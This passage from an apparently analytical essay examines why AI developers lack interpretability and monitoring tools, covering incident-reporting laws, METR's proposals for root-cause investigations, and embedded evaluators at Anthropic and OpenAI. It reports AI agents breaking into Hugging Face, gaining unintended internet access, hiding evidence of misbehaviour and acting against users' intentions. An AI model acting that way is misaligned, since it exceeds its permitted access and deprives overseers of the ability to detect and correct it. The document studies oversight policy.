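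OpenAI had earlier lost people with this experience. Fortune (2024) lists Steven Bills, who helped build Transformer Debugger, among the safety researchers who left that year. It also lists Jeffrey Wu, another contributor to the GPT-4 autoencoder. A company can hire replacements, but they need time to learn its model code, and an internal tool may become outdated in the meantime.

A shortage of specialists is a weaker explanation for the absence of simple tools. Nanda wrote TransformerLens without a company's support, and Garçon's top layer took about 1,000 lines. A frontier developer also employs the engineers who wrote its training and inference software, so it needs some of their time more than it needs a rare specialist. Developers seldom publish the size of their interpretability or monitoring teams, and the figure of about 25 people for Superalignment covers all its research, so outsiders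 cannot tell whether developers lacked specialists or had them working on something else.

### Tools that many teams share

A tool can save a company more than it costs even if no single team would save enough to justify paying for it. Suppose a tool costs \$2 million and would save each of five teams \$600,000. The company would gain \$1 million by building it, but a team that paid for it alone would lose \$1.4 million. Unless a senior manager pays for the tool centrally, each team can sensibly wait for another to build it.

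Garçon did not have this problem because its main users, interpretability researchers, needed it enough to build it themselves. Other teams then used it at little extra cost.

No developer has said publicly that it went without an inspection tool because no team would take responsibility for it. Of the four explanations, this one has the least direct evidence, perhaps because companies rarely describe their internal budget disputes. Teams do fail to share information, as they did with OpenAI's message board and Microsoft's missing monitors, but that is a different problem from having no team responsible for a tool.

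In October 2026 METR called for companies to treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. If a company accepted this, its security team would be the obvious owner of the tools. The company could fund them as it already funds locks and access controls, without asking each research team to show that they save money.

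### Secrecy and outside supply

Outside researchers can do little to inspect a model whose weights they cannot load. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded \$9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs NNsight experiments. That is less than a twentieth of what Goodfire raised in its two later rounds, but a larger grant would not have given researchers access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, because that requires the developer's permission.

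Developers have reasons for refusing outside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as compute and training details. Secrecy does not explain why a company's own staff lack a tool, since they can already access the weights, but it does deprive the company of unpaid work by outsiders. Users of open models got TransformerLens, NNsight and vLLM's capture feature from people outside the companies that trained the models, while a closed developer has to write its own tools or adapt public ones.

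Secrecy also weakens the pressure to invest, because outsiders cannot criticize a developer for lacking a tool they have never heard of. Since the Hugging Face incident, some of that pressure has come from politicians. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had sent Altman 16 questions about the incident, with answers due by 1 October 2026, ahead of a planned Senate subcommittee investigation.

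### When reporting laws start the clock

Incident-reporting laws could make developers invest in detection, but the deadlines in these laws start only when a developer knows about an incident. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

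| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, as the governor's office described it at signing | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

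OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI recognised this on 20 July. If all three rules had applied, the deadlines would have fallen on 4 August, 23 July and 25 July. Under each rule, the clock would have started only when OpenAI noticed the incident, however long that took. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was somewhat stricter, because it also started the clock once a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

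SB 53 probably would not have covered the break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes the problem for US lawmakers as what to do about serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. The EU code fits the break-in better because it names cyberattacks, although OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the agents.

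None of these rules requires a developer to store activations or build interpretability tools. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer could meet this requirement with text monitors alone. The EU code goes further on records, since signatories investigate the causes of serious incidents, including the inputs and outputs involved, and keep the documentation for at least five years. This documentation covers what a company gathered about an incident, so it can't include telemetry that nobody recorded beforehand.

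On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. It covers incident response and loss of control. Two days earlier, OpenAI's agents had gained unintended access to the internet, and seven weeks later its evaluations still had no chain-of-thought monitors. The law and the code had prompted OpenAI to write down its procedures, which is useful, but had not led it to add those monitors.

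### What METR asked for

About a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in, METR set out what independent researchers would need to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Companies would log incidents systematically and commission deeper investigations of the worst ones. Outsiders would lead these investigations or at least review them. Investigators would try to establish what motivated the agents, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause.

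METR did not ask for stored activations, but almost everything it wanted depends on records that a developer has to decide to keep.

| Request | What the developer must still have |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The exact weights, and hardware to run them |
| Read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments | Unedited logs, tool results and environment code |
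| Search training data with prompt-based classifiers | Training data and the attempts made during reinforcement learning |
| Remove parts of the training data and retrain | An earlier checkpoint, the data and a large amount of compute |
| Interview staff | Employees who remember the events and feel free to talk |

If investigators could run the models and attach hooks, they could also recompute the activations. They would use classifiers on the training data for a different question, such as how often similar incidents had already happened during training.

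Retraining with some data removed, which METR presents as a further step, is by far the most expensive item. At the illustrative prices used earlier, one training run on the scale of Kimi K2 costs about \$4.1 million, so retraining from scratch for each of ten suspect datasets would cost \$41 million. A developer with a checkpoint from just before the suspect data would pay only to rerun the training after that point. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

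During their visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues got much of what METR wanted for describing the incident but little of what it wanted for finding the cause, because they could not run the main model and its training was outside the scope of their report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR had already gone further in a pilot. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The published report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their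 users' intentions.

In September 2026 the heads of frontier companies committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

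Under the earlier, stricter terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. The company could have vetoed or redacted anything they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

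Evaluators who can open internal tools see much more confidential information than reviewers who see only a prepared document. This deeper access probably makes METR's conclusions better informed, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms differ a good deal from one another and from Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
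|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | What employees tell them needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
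| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and past transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers analysing model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Only Goodfire's assignment is described as reading model internals. Goodfire is to monitor and debug training runs, which is close to what an internal tooling team does, and Mowshowitz remarks that the assignment looks a lot like contract work. This also makes it the clearest case of a developer bringing in the scarce skills from outside. METR's assignment at OpenAI is the closest to what METR requested in July, because the evaluators can sample checkpoints from a real training run and look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed.

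Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and it calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the compute. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly essential to the agreement.

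On 12 September, Altman promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is normal for security flaws, but a long one would let a company present every fault as already solved. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover internal agent monitoring, among other subjects, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

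Evaluators seem less constrained by money than by access. METR said in August that it had raised about \$71 million in commitments in six months, partly to evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents. By contrast, three people had spent just six days at OpenAI that summer.

### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

A developer that must report the incidents it knows about could avoid some reports by not looking. How strong that temptation is depends on whether the fault would come to light anyway. Let $q$ be the chance that a fault exists, $u$ the chance that it would become public without an internal tool, $L$ the loss the company would then suffer, and $R$ the cost of reporting it. If the tool prevents the loss but always leads to a report, it is worth buying when its cost $C$ satisfies

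$$C < q\,[\,uL - (1-u)R\,]$$

Without a duty to report, the limit on what is worth spending on the tool would be $quL$. With a 20% chance of a fault, a \$10 million loss and a \$1 million reporting cost, the effect of the duty depends on how likely the fault is to surface anyway. If that chance is 80%, the duty lowers the limit only slightly, from \$1.6 million to \$1.56 million. If it is 10%, the duty lowers the limit from \$200,000 to \$20,000.

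The incentive is therefore weakest for faults that only internal inspection would reveal. It is even weaker if those faults harm people outside the company, because $L$ includes only the company's own losses.

No public account so far shows a developer leaving out a monitor to avoid having to report what it finds, though a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it. Current laws set the reporting threshold so high that most of what a monitor finds would not be reportable. Four companies also voluntarily gave METR non-public information for its report, which covers 44 incidents. The problem could grow if legislators lowered the threshold to cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face but still started the reporting deadline only when an incident is discovered.

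They could reduce the risk by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by counting from the day a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the fault. Lighter penalties for prompt reports would lower $R$. SB 53's whistleblower protections raise $u$, since an employee who knows about a fault may disclose it. Evaluators who work inside the company also raise $u$, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

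### What developers do not publish

Three facts would help outsiders judge the explanations for delay, and developers generally publish none of them:

- What they spend on inspection tools. OpenAI's 20% monitoring figure lacks a denominator, just as the 2023 pledge lacked a schedule.
- When each tool started running. Garçon's 2021 date is an exception. OpenAI has not said when it first ran activation classifiers on its own agents, so nobody can compare that date with the faults they might have caught.
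- How long they keep checkpoints, training telemetry and agents' transcripts. Customers can look up how long a company stores their conversations, but the companies publish no equivalent schedule for these records.

Anthropic's argument about commercial sensitivity applies best to spending, because a detailed budget could show rivals how much compute a company has and what it uses that compute for. The argument applies poorly to retention periods, because a competitor learns almost nothing from the fact that a developer keeps transcripts for six months. Investigators need to know the retention period because transcripts may be deleted before an investigation starts.
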